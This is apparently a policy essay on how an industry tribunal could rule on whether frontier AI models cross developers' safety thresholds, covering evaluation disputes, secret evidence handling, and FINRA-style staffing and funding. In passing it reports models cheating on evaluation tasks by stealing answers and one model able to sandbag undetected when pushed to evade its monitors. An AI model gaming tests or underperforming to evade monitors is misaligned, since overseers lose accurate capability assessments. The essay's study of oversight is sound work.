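|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Under | Over |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Over | Over |
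| Success | More than 270 hours | – | Over | Over |

The fourth column treats the estimate as the middle of the plausible range. In the last column, the model counts as under the threshold only if the whole interval lies below 24 hours. The model fails that test even under METR's usual method, which gives an interval that runs up to 40 hours.

Under the complainant's standard, the ruling for any threshold between 11.3 and 270 hours would depend on how the panel counted cheating. With a 100-hour threshold, for example, Sol would be below it if the panel discarded the cheating and above it if the panel counted cheating as success.

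The panel could apply METR's usual rule to everyone, which existed before anyone saw Sol's results. But the rule suits some thresholds better than others. If a threshold concerns research work, a model that steals the answer has not done the work, though it might have been able to. If the threshold concerns hacking, stealing the answer is itself some evidence of the capability. The panel would have to decide based on the threshold's wording.

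METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which means fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A panel could accept the conclusion as expert opinion, but it would have to consider that some of the supporting data came from the company under complaint. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

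### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports another case of one model getting very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

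ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous capability, but a test that did could have the same problem. With a threshold of 80%, the ruling would depend only on the harness. Astra scored below 80% in the Standard harness at every reasoning setting tested, and at least 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with no reasoning. With a threshold of 50%, the ruling would also depend on the reasoning setting, because in the Standard harness Astra scored at least 54.8% on the three highest settings and at most 38.6% on the three lowest.

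OpenAI's own wording would help the panel here. OpenAI promises to test models at their highest-capability settings with the best available scaffolds (harnesses and other supporting software), because an attacker would use them too. A panel applying that text would use the 99.9% figure. That choice also fits ARC Prize's explanation of the two figures. The Standard harness is for comparing models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A danger threshold is about what someone could get the model to do, so the higher figure is the relevant one.

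Developers usually want high scores on a public benchmark. In July 2026 OpenAI objected to Sol's low results in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the settings that raised them. In a dispute over a safety threshold, the same company would benefit from the lower score and could defend it as the like-for-like figure. A code could prevent this by setting a rule before testing, for instance that the highest score from any credible harness counts.

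That rule would not help with a better harness that nobody has built yet. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection when pushed to evade its monitors.

### Treating a model as over the threshold

If tests show only the minimum a model can do, a developer can never be sure that the model is below a threshold. Precautionary classification therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to apply the stronger safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold. At the PMCPA, the complainant bears the burden of proof.

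OpenAI's assessment of Astra changed in less than a month. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. It tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model had reached the threshold. It released Astra two days later.

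A panel could have reviewed much of this. OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" the Critical level, so the panel could have checked whether the new controls began as soon as the company forecast that a model would reach that level. It could also have checked whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August.

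A complainant might say that continuing any work breached the halt. OpenAI could answer that the halt did not apply until it had found the model to be Critical, or that it had already specified the safeguards. Both answers depend on the text and on dated documents. Most panels would need technical help to decide whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

Claude Opus 5.5 is a harder case because Anthropic decided that the model was over one threshold and under the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model treats it as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying for CB-2. It said these weaknesses limited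 the model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts.

This is a reasoned case for ruling CB-2 out, not just a lack of proof that the model is over the threshold. But a panel would struggle to check it. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR assessed the public evidence for Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.1 and noted that the finding depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. A panel would have to recruit its own specialists to repeat them.

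The panel could examine the wording more easily. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, reports that Anthropic reworded the threshold in version 3.3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The older text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer text, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

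The difference could matter a great deal to a ruling, because a model that cannot replace the best specialists might still help a moderately resourced team. Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5.5 therefore addresses the newer wording better than the older one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the policy, so a panel that applied the text in force in September would use the updated version. The panel could still say publicly whether it agreed that the change was only a clarification.

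| Decision | What a panel could review | What it could not easily review |
|---|---|---|
| Astra might be Critical (August) | Whether the promised controls and pauses followed, and when | Whether the early results justified the concern |
| Astra is Critical (September) | Whether OpenAI had specified the required safeguards before it continued development | Whether those safeguards reduce the risk enough |
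| Opus 5.5 treated as CB-1 | Whether the matching safeguards were in place at release | Whether the model really has the capability, though few people would complain about a cautious answer |
| Opus 5.5 is not CB-2 | Which wording applied, and whether Anthropic ran and recorded its tests | Whether the model's weaknesses really rule CB-2 out |

Precaution removes some disputes, but if every test gives only a lower bound, a strict reading of "cannot rule out" would put every new model over every threshold. Developers therefore have to decide when their evidence is good enough, and they may be stricter in some cases than in others. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 records that the company applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. If a developer was cautious about one threshold but not another, a panel could ask it to explain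 why.

### The comparison with advertising

When an advertiser makes a technical claim, the NAD only has to decide whether the evidence supports it, not how well the product works. A panel could likewise examine the evidence for a developer's claim that a model is below a threshold.

The analogy with advertising disputes holds in several ways. The company made the claim and holds the evidence, so it is reasonable to expect the company to produce it. Careful readers can also spot some mismatches between a claim and its evidence without specialist knowledge. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so the comparison mixed two different tests. TNW admits that its own coverage had repeated the figures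 without that caveat. An advertising panel could deal with such a comparison without deciding how intelligent either model is.

Unlike an advertiser, which usually claims that its product can do something and can show this with a good test, a developer claims that its model cannot do something. If the model fails a test, that shows only that it did not succeed under those conditions. A panel would therefore need to look closely at how hard the developer tried to draw out the ability.

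The consequences also differ. An advertiser that cannot support a claim can drop it and keep selling the product, but a developer that cannot support its claim that a model is below the threshold has to treat the model as above it, which may mean delaying a release or restricting access. A panel that applied the advertising rule to frontier AI would in effect be ordering precautionary classification. The argument for doing so is that a wrong answer could do far more harm than a misleading advertisement, but a developer would also fight the ruling much harder than an advertiser would.

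### Judging the process and leaving the science alone

Supporters of a tribunal can reply that a panel could review a developer's process rather than the substance of its decision. The panel would ask whether the developer ran the tests it promised, recorded the results and acted on them, and would not need to decide whether the model crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's framework includes many steps that a process panel could check. Every model the framework covers must go through automated tests before release. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. A panel could ask for the report, compare the tests that were run with those promised, and check the dates.

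This approach works well for Astra. The company published many of its test results, disclosed a doubt and described the steps it took in response. A panel with access to internal records could check whether every activity that did not meet the new controls had stopped, without deciding whether a browser and an operating system count as "many".

The approach also works fairly well for the two harnesses, where the process question is whether the developer used the best available setup, as its framework promises. If OpenAI had relied only on a 62.7% score for a safety test, its July article about harness settings would have been strong evidence against it. But the panel can enforce this promise only if someone has already found the better setup.

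A panel reviewing only METR's process could find no fault with its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and still not know whether the model was over a 24-hour threshold. METR followed its usual method, explained the problem and published all three figures. A code could specify in advance what happens when a test gives no usable result. If it specified that the model counts as over the threshold, the panel could apply the rule without deciding a scientific question. But if the same rule had applied to the self-improvement threshold, Sol would have counted as capable of fully automated AI research, which METR believed it was not.

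Process review helps least with Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that external evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release. If Anthropic also ran every promised test and kept good records, its decision would pass the review. But a careful, honest and well-documented decision can still be wrong about the important question, which is whether the model's weaknesses rule out CB-2.

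Loosely worded commitments are a further problem. OpenAI says that its threshold decisions reflect "holistic judgment" as well as test results, so a score above an indicative threshold does not by itself put the company in breach. Its leadership can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. OpenAI says it expects to update the framework before any model reaches the Critical level, but a panel might well read "expect" as something less than a commitment. A panel that checks only whether a company followed its own process will find few breaches if that process allows almost anything.

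A panel could also review whether a developer's decision was reasonable on the evidence, even if its members might have decided differently. Courts often review expert regulators' decisions this way. Suppose a developer counted Astra's 16 refusals and partial answers as wrong and declared the model safely under the 80% threshold. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with a version of the model that rarely refuses, so a panel could reject that reasoning as inconsistent with the company's own method. The panel could not use this approach to choose between 0.5 and 0.6 as the threshold on a protein test, because reasonable experts could defend either.

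### Whether a ruling would come in time

A ruling on one model may arrive after the developer has replaced it. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 on 24 July, and the one for Opus 5.5 on 22 September, at intervals of 57 and 60 days. At the PMCPA's recent pace of about a year per complaint, a ruling on an Opus model would arrive after about six newer ones had come out.

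The NAD's track for complex evidence would come closer, with a decision about six weeks after the final meeting. That would leave roughly two weeks for the complaint, the company's reply and the meeting, which is very little time if the panel needs test records the company does not want to release.

A late ruling could still be useful. Anthropic's finding on Opus 5.5 relied heavily on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, so a mistake about the earlier model could carry over to the later one. A ruling on Mythos 5.1 would help with Opus 5.5 and perhaps with its successor. So would a ruling on what "many" means or how to count cheating.

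A late ruling cannot undo harm that has already happened. An interim order could require the developer to treat the model as over the threshold until the panel decides. This would burden users. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and Anthropic is trying to reduce false alarms from Opus 5.5's safeguards. These burdens are mostly temporary, whereas the harm from a catastrophic attack may be permanent.

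Interim orders would also give rivals a reason to file weak complaints, since each complaint could delay a competitor's release by weeks. Someone like the PMCPA's case preparation manager could screen complaints first. Granting an order might require evidence such as a published score above the developer's own indicative threshold, or a credible harness that produces one. Astra's raw score of 55.78% on the virology test, where the threshold was 31%, would have met that standard on the day OpenAI published it.

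## Hearing hazardous or secret evidence

A panel cannot decide most threshold disputes without the developer's test records, but the developer may have good reasons to withhold them, since some could help a person make a weapon and others could help a competitor. The right precaution depends on who could do harm with a document, so a panel should sort the evidence on that basis before choosing a procedure.

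### Four kinds of sensitive evidence

The records of tests for biological and chemical risk include the questions, the model's answers and specialists' notes on which were right. A malicious reader could learn from the right answers, and nobody can take that knowledge back. Publishing the records also spoils the test, because later models may train on the questions and score well from memory.

Cyber tests can produce a list of flaws in other companies' software. When Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser, the browser's users were at risk, though they would have had no part in a dispute about OpenAI's framework. The danger shrinks once the browser's maker fixes the flaws and users install the update.

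A developer's trade secrets include its training methods, release plans and techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Most members of the public could not use this information, but a rival could exploit it at once. The Sedona Conference, a US legal research institute, warns that public disclosure in a lawsuit could destroy a trade secret's value. It advises courts to restrict access only as much as needed to protect the secret.

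Governments hold the fourth kind, classified findings about what a model can do. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was a national security asset. They expect a body that tests frontier models to produce such information quickly, and to attract spies because it would see every developer's models before release. An executive order on voluntary review of frontier models has already left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are covered, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A Senate bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would have the Department of Energy run evaluations, some of them classified.

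| Evidence | Main danger | How long the danger lasts | Who can agree to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical test content | Someone uses it to make a weapon | Indefinitely | Whoever wrote the test, though a panel might still refuse to publish it |
| Unpatched software flaws | An attacker strikes before the fix | Until users install the fix | The software's maker, usually with the finder |
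| Trade secrets | A rival copies them | Until rivals catch up | The developer |
| Classified findings | A hostile state learns what the government knows | Until the government declassifies them | The government |

A biologist who works for a rival developer probably has similar test questions in her own company's files, so she can read the biological material fairly safely and help the panel assess it. But showing her the trade secrets could help a competitor. Marking the whole file confidential would keep her from seeing either. It would also let the developer hide an embarrassing record among the dangerous ones, and few panel members would overrule a claim that a document could help terrorists. The panel should therefore ask for a separate reason for restricting each passage.

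### An invented complaint

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that, before each release, outside biologists will spend 200 hours trying to get dangerous help from a version of the model that rarely refuses. The developer releases a new model, classes it as below the biological threshold and reports that outside experts tested it. A monitoring group hears that the biologists had only 40 hours, with a version that refused many of their questions. The group complains to an industry tribunal that the developer under-tested the model, and a biologist at a rival developer offers to help.

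The developer has four relevant records: a log of testing hours and model versions, the questions and answers, a note on the testers' techniques, and a classified assessment by a government institute. The log would settle most of the complaint and contains nothing a weapon-maker could use. The questions and answers matter only if the developer argues that it learned as much from 40 hours of testing as it would have from 200.

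### What the law lets a developer black out

Before it complains, the group has only what the developer has published. California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. A developer may redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

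This helps a tribunal because the full records should still exist when a complaint arrives, but the redaction clause does not require the developer to send them to anyone. The developer may also have nothing to redact, since a summary can leave out the number of hours. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law exempts those summaries from public-records requests and limits access to staff who need to know, so a private tribunal would have no claim to them.

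New York dropped a stricter rule, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that required developers to give the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols. Under the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, developers instead send reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a redaction rule like California's, which requires developers to explain redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. The new office can add reporting requirements, so it might restore some of the lost access.

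Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can read unredacted material, but the developer may forbid copying or note-taking and may require the auditor to read it on site. In the invented case, the auditor could compare the log with the promise of 200 hours and would have to report any material deviation. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General would then receive a redacted copy of the report. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full one. Yet the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to receive some.

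The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill introduced in the US House of Representatives, would go further by requiring developers to send a new Under Secretary of Commerce an unredacted copy of any document they publish with redactions. The bill is less clear about annual audit reports, because a separate clause gives officials access only to a redacted version. In September 2026 LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in a House committee. Australia announced plans for a frontier AI law on 10 November 2026. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), it has not yet decided how to balance outside scrutiny against developers' commercial secrets. An Australian parliamentary committee also recommended limits on how the government can use a company's voluntary disclosures against it. A tribunal would need a similar rule, because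 a developer may fear that prosecutors will later read the log it hands over.

None of these laws gives an industry tribunal access to evidence. The tribunal's own code would have to require members to hand over unredacted records, and the tribunal would then need a safe way to hear that evidence.

### Four ways to hear the evidence

#### Sealed submissions

An advertiser in an NAD case can ask that its challenger not see confidential data. It gives NAD staff the full submission and its reasons for secrecy. The challenger receives a redacted copy with a summary of the methods, the results and the advertiser's main arguments, and can reply to the summary. The published decision leaves out the confidential data.

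In the invented case, the monitoring group's ability to argue its complaint would depend on how much the summary had to contain. If the summary had to state the hours and the model version, the group could argue nearly all of its complaint without seeing the biological questions. But only the panel would read the answers, so the group could not point out a dangerous answer that the developer's scorers had marked as harmless. The panel would need its own biologist to catch such errors.

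#### Confidentiality rings

Opposing companies in competition cases often have to read each other's prices and contracts. The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal handles this with a confidentiality ring, a list of named people who may read the confidential documents. Most are outside lawyers and economists, and each promises not to share the contents, even with the client. Members of the ring can respond to the evidence in full. The tribunal then publishes its judgment without the confidential passages.

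A confidentiality ring would let the monitoring group's lawyer and an outside biologist read the log, the answers and the note on techniques. The rival's biologist could join a narrower ring for the questions and answers only. Their promises of secrecy would be weaker than promises made to a court. Someone who breaks an undertaking to a court can go to prison for contempt, whereas a private tribunal could sue for breach of contract or, if the person worked for a member, discipline that member. Those penalties may be enough to protect a trade secret, but they would do much less to protect material that a single leak makes available for ever.

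#### Substitutes for classified evidence

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs the use of classified information in federal criminal trials in the United States. Before it, a defendant could threaten to reveal secrets in court and hope that prosecutors would drop the case. Now a defendant who wants to use classified information has to notify the government in advance, and the judge can decide in a closed hearing whether it is relevant. The government may offer a substitute, such as a summary or an admission of certain facts, which the judge accepts only if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. Defence lawyers need security clearance to read the originals, but the jury and the public usually hear the substitute. If the government offers no adequate substitute, the judge can dismiss charges.

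The Act would not apply to a private tribunal, but a panel could also use a substitute for classified evidence. If the developer relied on the classified assessment, everyone might hear one agreed sentence: a government institute tested the model in March and did not find that it had crossed the threshold. The group could object that the sentence leaves out how hard the institute tried.

The penalty is harder to copy in the invented case because the government is not a party. In a criminal trial, the government both owns the secret and brings the case, so withholding the secret can hurt its own prosecution. A panel that dismissed the complaint because the government withheld its assessment would punish the monitoring group for the government's decision. It would be fairer to ignore the assessment and leave the developer to prove its case with other evidence.

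According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. A Secretary who withheld the evidence would therefore risk losing.

#### Closed hearings

British courts can exclude a party from a hearing on secret evidence. Parliament introduced this for immigration cases in 1997 and extended it to civil cases generally in 2013. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, reads the evidence and argues for the excluded party. After reading it, the advocate normally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with that party. The party may receive a short account of the evidence, known as a gist. The court publishes an open judgment and keeps the secret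 reasons in a closed one.

This would harm the monitoring group less than it harms a man facing deportation, who may be able to prove that he was somewhere else on the day in question. The group was never in the developer's laboratory, so it has few facts of its own to add, and a special advocate assisted by a good biologist could make most of its arguments. The developer would be harmed far more if the secret evidence were a government finding against it, because its own staff would know best why a test had gone wrong.

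| Procedure | What the complainant learns | What the rival's expert learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed submission | The summary, including the 40 hours if the rules require it | Only the published decision, unless her company is the complainant | Whether the evidence supported the developer's claim |
| Confidentiality ring | Its lawyer and biologist read the file, but its staff do not | The questions and answers, if the panel admits her to that part | The ruling, with gaps |
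| Substitute | One agreed sentence about the classified assessment | The same sentence | The same sentence |
| Closed hearing | A gist and the open ruling | Only the open ruling, unless the special advocate hires her | The open ruling |

A panel could use several of these measures in one case. It could give the group the log, restrict the note on techniques to a confidentiality ring, ask its own biologist to read the questions and answers, and accept a substitute for the classified assessment. Most of the hearing could then stay open. *Interests often cited in opposing a presumption of access*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes a case at the opposite extreme. In *M.K.B. v. Warden*, American courts kept secret the entire case of a man who had been jailed for five months. The Supreme Court refused to let 23 media and public-interest groups intervene and let the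 government file a completely secret brief.

### What secrecy costs

A ruling without published reasons cannot guide anyone who was not at the hearing. At one case a year, the average wait for a second ruling of a given type is six years. If the panel could publish useful reasons in only half of its cases, the average wait for a second ruling with useful reasons would be 12 years.

Splitting each ruling into an open part and a closed annex would recover much of the loss. The panel can decide in public whether "200 hours" means 200 hours for each biologist or for the whole team, because that is a question about wording. An explanation of how a particular answer from the model could have helped a weapon-maker belongs in the closed annex. Since 2019 English courts have kept a library of closed judgments that judges and cleared lawyers can consult. An AI tribunal could do the same with its annexes,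 although a developer planning next year's tests would still see only the open part.

The panel would also have to review proposed redactions, as courts do. In *OCP S.A. v. United States* (2025), the US International Trade Commission asked the court to remove five passages from an opinion before publication, and Judge Vaden granted only part of the request. In a 2025 New Jersey case involving the Port Authority, appeal judges privately read the full documents. They approved limited redactions, mostly for bank details and security, and told the trial judge to reconsider the other proposed redactions against six factors. An AI panel that did this for every ruling would need time and technical help.

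Sometimes neither side in a dispute wants the evidence published. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Mendenhall, 2015) contrasts two American lawsuits between commercial rivals. In *Monsanto v. DuPont*, the court unsealed documents at Monsanto's request after weighing the public's interest against DuPont's. In *Apple v. Samsung*, neither company asked to unseal the documents. The trial judge decided to unseal them anyway, but an appeal court reversed the decision. Two AI developers might likewise prefer a closed hearing, particularly if each expected to be accused one day. A tribunal could require its chair to argue for publication or let outside groups apply for it.

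Cleared experts are also scarce. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify under that state's law at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Requiring a security clearance would shrink the pool further. Suppose 200 people could competently judge a biological test. If half had no recent ties to a developer and a quarter of those held a clearance, 25 would remain, and some of them would work for the institute whose assessment was in dispute.

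Rivals on the panel create a different problem. The drug-company executives on the PMCPA's Appeal Board learn little of commercial value from a competitor's newsletter. An AI executive who read the testers' note would learn how a competitor draws out its model's abilities and perhaps where its safeguards fail, and would take that knowledge back to work. Developers already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, but each chooses what to share. The simplest solution is to let executives help interpret the code and decide penalties without seeing the evidence.

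### When someone else runs the test

A panel could avoid handling the most dangerous material by sending a tester to work on the developer's premises and report back. The tester could be one of the embedded evaluators whom some developers have promised to admit. Alternatively, a government institute could test the model in its own secure facilities and tell the panel only its conclusion. Either arrangement would keep the test questions and the model's answers from the parties, the rival and most of the panel.

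Whether the panel is still judging the case depends on what the institute reports to it. If the institute reports only that the developer complied with its framework, then the institute has interpreted the promise, found the facts and applied one to the other, and the panel merely approves the result. Suppose instead the institute reports that the developer tested for 40 hours with a version that refused 30% of questions, and that the institute's own testers, with 200 hours and a version that rarely refused, obtained dangerous help in 3 of 20 tasks. The panel still has to decide whether the developer broke its promise, whether the breach was serious and what should follow. It could reach a different answer from the institute on the same report, which is a fair test of whether it is still judging.

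Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: unclassified ratings, findings that stay confidential to the developer, and classified details. A panel that received only the ratings would be in a weak position, so the rules would have to give it the confidential findings too. Nguyen and colleagues recommend settling these levels before the first classified finding, because people tend to apply national-security labels more and more widely when nobody has defined them.

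The panel also needs a way to catch a bad report. It could ask a cleared scientist with no link to the tester to read a random sample of the answers. If the tester had scored 50 of 500 answers wrongly, a sample of 30 would have about a 4% chance of containing none of the errors. If only 25 were wrong, that chance would be about 20%. A small sample would therefore usually expose widespread errors while showing one extra person 6% of the hazardous material, but it would probably miss a single dangerous answer that the tester had overlooked.

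Sampling cannot reveal tests that the developer never allowed. Nguyen and colleagues note that evaluators currently get access at the company's discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed independent auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations, describe any material limits on their access in their reports. A tribunal could adopt the same rule and also assume that a test the developer blocked would have gone badly for the developer.

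If the government will release only a conclusion, the panel can still decide on a penalty, a corrective statement or an order to retest. Its ruling should name the institute as the body that found the facts, so that a developer or complainant who disagrees knows whose work to challenge.

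## Staffing, funding and enforcing with only a few members

The people who review the evidence in a case should have nothing to gain from the ruling. FINRA can find such people because it oversees about 3,200 firms. An AI body might have five members or a dozen, and nearly all of them would compete with the company named in the complaint.

### How FINRA governs 3,200 firms

Public governors hold 11 of the 22 seats on FINRA's Board of Governors, industry governors hold 10, and the chief executive holds the last. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm or a self-regulatory organization. They outnumber industry governors but lack a majority. The board can grow to 25 members, and any extra seats go to public governors. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the split as 12 public to 10 industry governors.

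FINRA's member firms elect seven of its industry governors: three for large firms, three for small firms and one for mid-size firms. When FINRA (2026) announced this year's election, it had 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones, which is one large-firm governor for every 52 firms and one small-firm governor for every 949.

A public majority does not guarantee a board's independence. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually move the board away from public priorities. FINRA's current public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, who understand the business from having worked in it.

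The industry funds FINRA, which had operating revenue of $1.66 billion in 2025 and about 3,700 employees at the end of the year. According to FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026), roughly two-thirds of the revenue comes from fees that depend on a firm's income, its trading volume and the number of brokers it registers. FINRA must file every fee change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.

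Appeals within FINRA go to the National Adjudicatory Council, a committee with industry and outside members. FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions* explains that a sanction does not take effect while the panel's decision is on appeal. An appeal can take years. In March 2022 a panel expelled Alpine Securities for charging unreasonable fees and misappropriating clients' assets. InvestmentNews' *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities* (2025) reports that the council upheld the expulsion three years later, then put it on hold again until the SEC had reviewed it.

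### A panel drawn from five companies

FINRA's *9231. Appointment by the Chief Hearing Officer of Hearing Panel* requires the two industry panelists in each case to work for a member firm or to have retired from one. A panelist with a conflict of interest has to withdraw. FINRA's *9234. Hearing Panel or Extended Hearing Panel* then lets the Chief Hearing Officer appoint a replacement, and requires two replacements if both panelists leave. This works only if there are people left to appoint. FINRA had thousands of firms to draw on, yet in 2014 it asked the SEC to approve a larger pool of panelists (Federal Register, 2014).

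Suppose five developers, A to E, set up a tribunal and each supplies one panel member. B complains that A released a model without finishing the tests it had promised. The panel members from A and B withdraw, and the other three decide the case by majority vote.

All three are A's rivals. Assume that A's new model earns $1 billion a month and that the panel could order A to withdraw it for six weeks. A would lose about $1.5 billion in revenue. If the other four developers split half of that equally, C, D and E would each gain about $187.5 million by finding A in breach.

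They may also have a reason to clear A. If C cut its own tests short last spring, a ruling against A would set a precedent that someone could soon use against C. Nobody outside the panel could tell which of these opposing motives had decided the case, so even a correct ruling would look suspect.

The problem is worse in practice because some companies own stakes in others. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Google has one in Anthropic. If the five members were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and Anthropic complained about OpenAI, Microsoft and Google ought to withdraw too, leaving only Meta to judge the case.

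If an outside group such as the Midas Project brought the complaint, only the accused would have to withdraw, but the four remaining members would still be its rivals. Expanding to a dozen members would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it, because developers selling to the same customers would each still have a stake in the outcome. Most of FINRA's panelists can be fair because their firms gain almost nothing when a distant brokerage loses a case. Retired employees could serve on some panels, but frontier AI is a young industry with few of them, and some would still hold shares in their former employer.

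The PMCPA avoids most of this by requiring independent members to outnumber executives on every appeal. An AI tribunal could go further and let only outsiders vote.

### Who pays, and who can leave

In his July article, Thomas puts the cost of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. A tribunal with 50 of them on its technical staff would cost at least $50 million a year, or $10 million per member if five members split the cost equally. If one left, the other four would have to pay $12.5 million each, or the tribunal would have to cut ten engineers. At FINRA, if every firm paid the same, one departure would raise the others' fees by about 0.03%.

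The money is a minor part of the threat, since a model that earns $1 billion a month brings in $10 million in about seven hours. The greater danger is that one developer could ignore a code that still bound the other four. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge over the same problem, so the remaining members might not stay long. Any member could therefore demand a gentler ruling as a condition of staying, and the panel would have to take the demand seriously.

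Brokerage firms can't make this threat because a firm that leaves FINRA generally can't do business with the public. But Joseph Hoefer, who heads AI work at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, points out in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983. He thinks an AI body could also start out voluntary and learn what works.

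A voluntary body could build up savings to protect itself against members leaving. FINRA aims to hold at least a year's spending in reserve. If an AI tribunal did the same and lost a member that paid a fifth of its budget, the reserve could cover the gap for five years. FINRA's reserve originally came from selling the Nasdaq stock exchange, but an AI tribunal would have to collect its reserve from members in advance.

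Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. The companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, spreading it across the industry, so no single developer could cut off the body's funding. Google and Microsoft sell computing power as well as developing models, so two likely members would still collect much of the money, but they could not withhold it if the law required them to pay.

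Nguyen and colleagues want a stricter separation, in which AI companies could pay for shared testing tools but only neutral sources would fund the writing of standards. They compare industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. The same argument applies to paying the panel members, who would cost much less than the engineers.

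### Why five companies might cooperate anyway

However, the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups are better than large ones at paying for things that benefit all their members.

Suppose the tribunal costs $50 million a year and saves the whole industry $200 million by preventing accidents and heading off harsher laws. If the industry had 50 equal companies, each would get $4 million of the benefit whether or not it paid, so each would be tempted to let the others pay. With five equal companies, each would get $40 million, nearly enough to justify paying the whole bill alone. A company with 30% of the industry would get $60 million and would gain even if nobody else contributed. Members of a small group also notice who has not paid.

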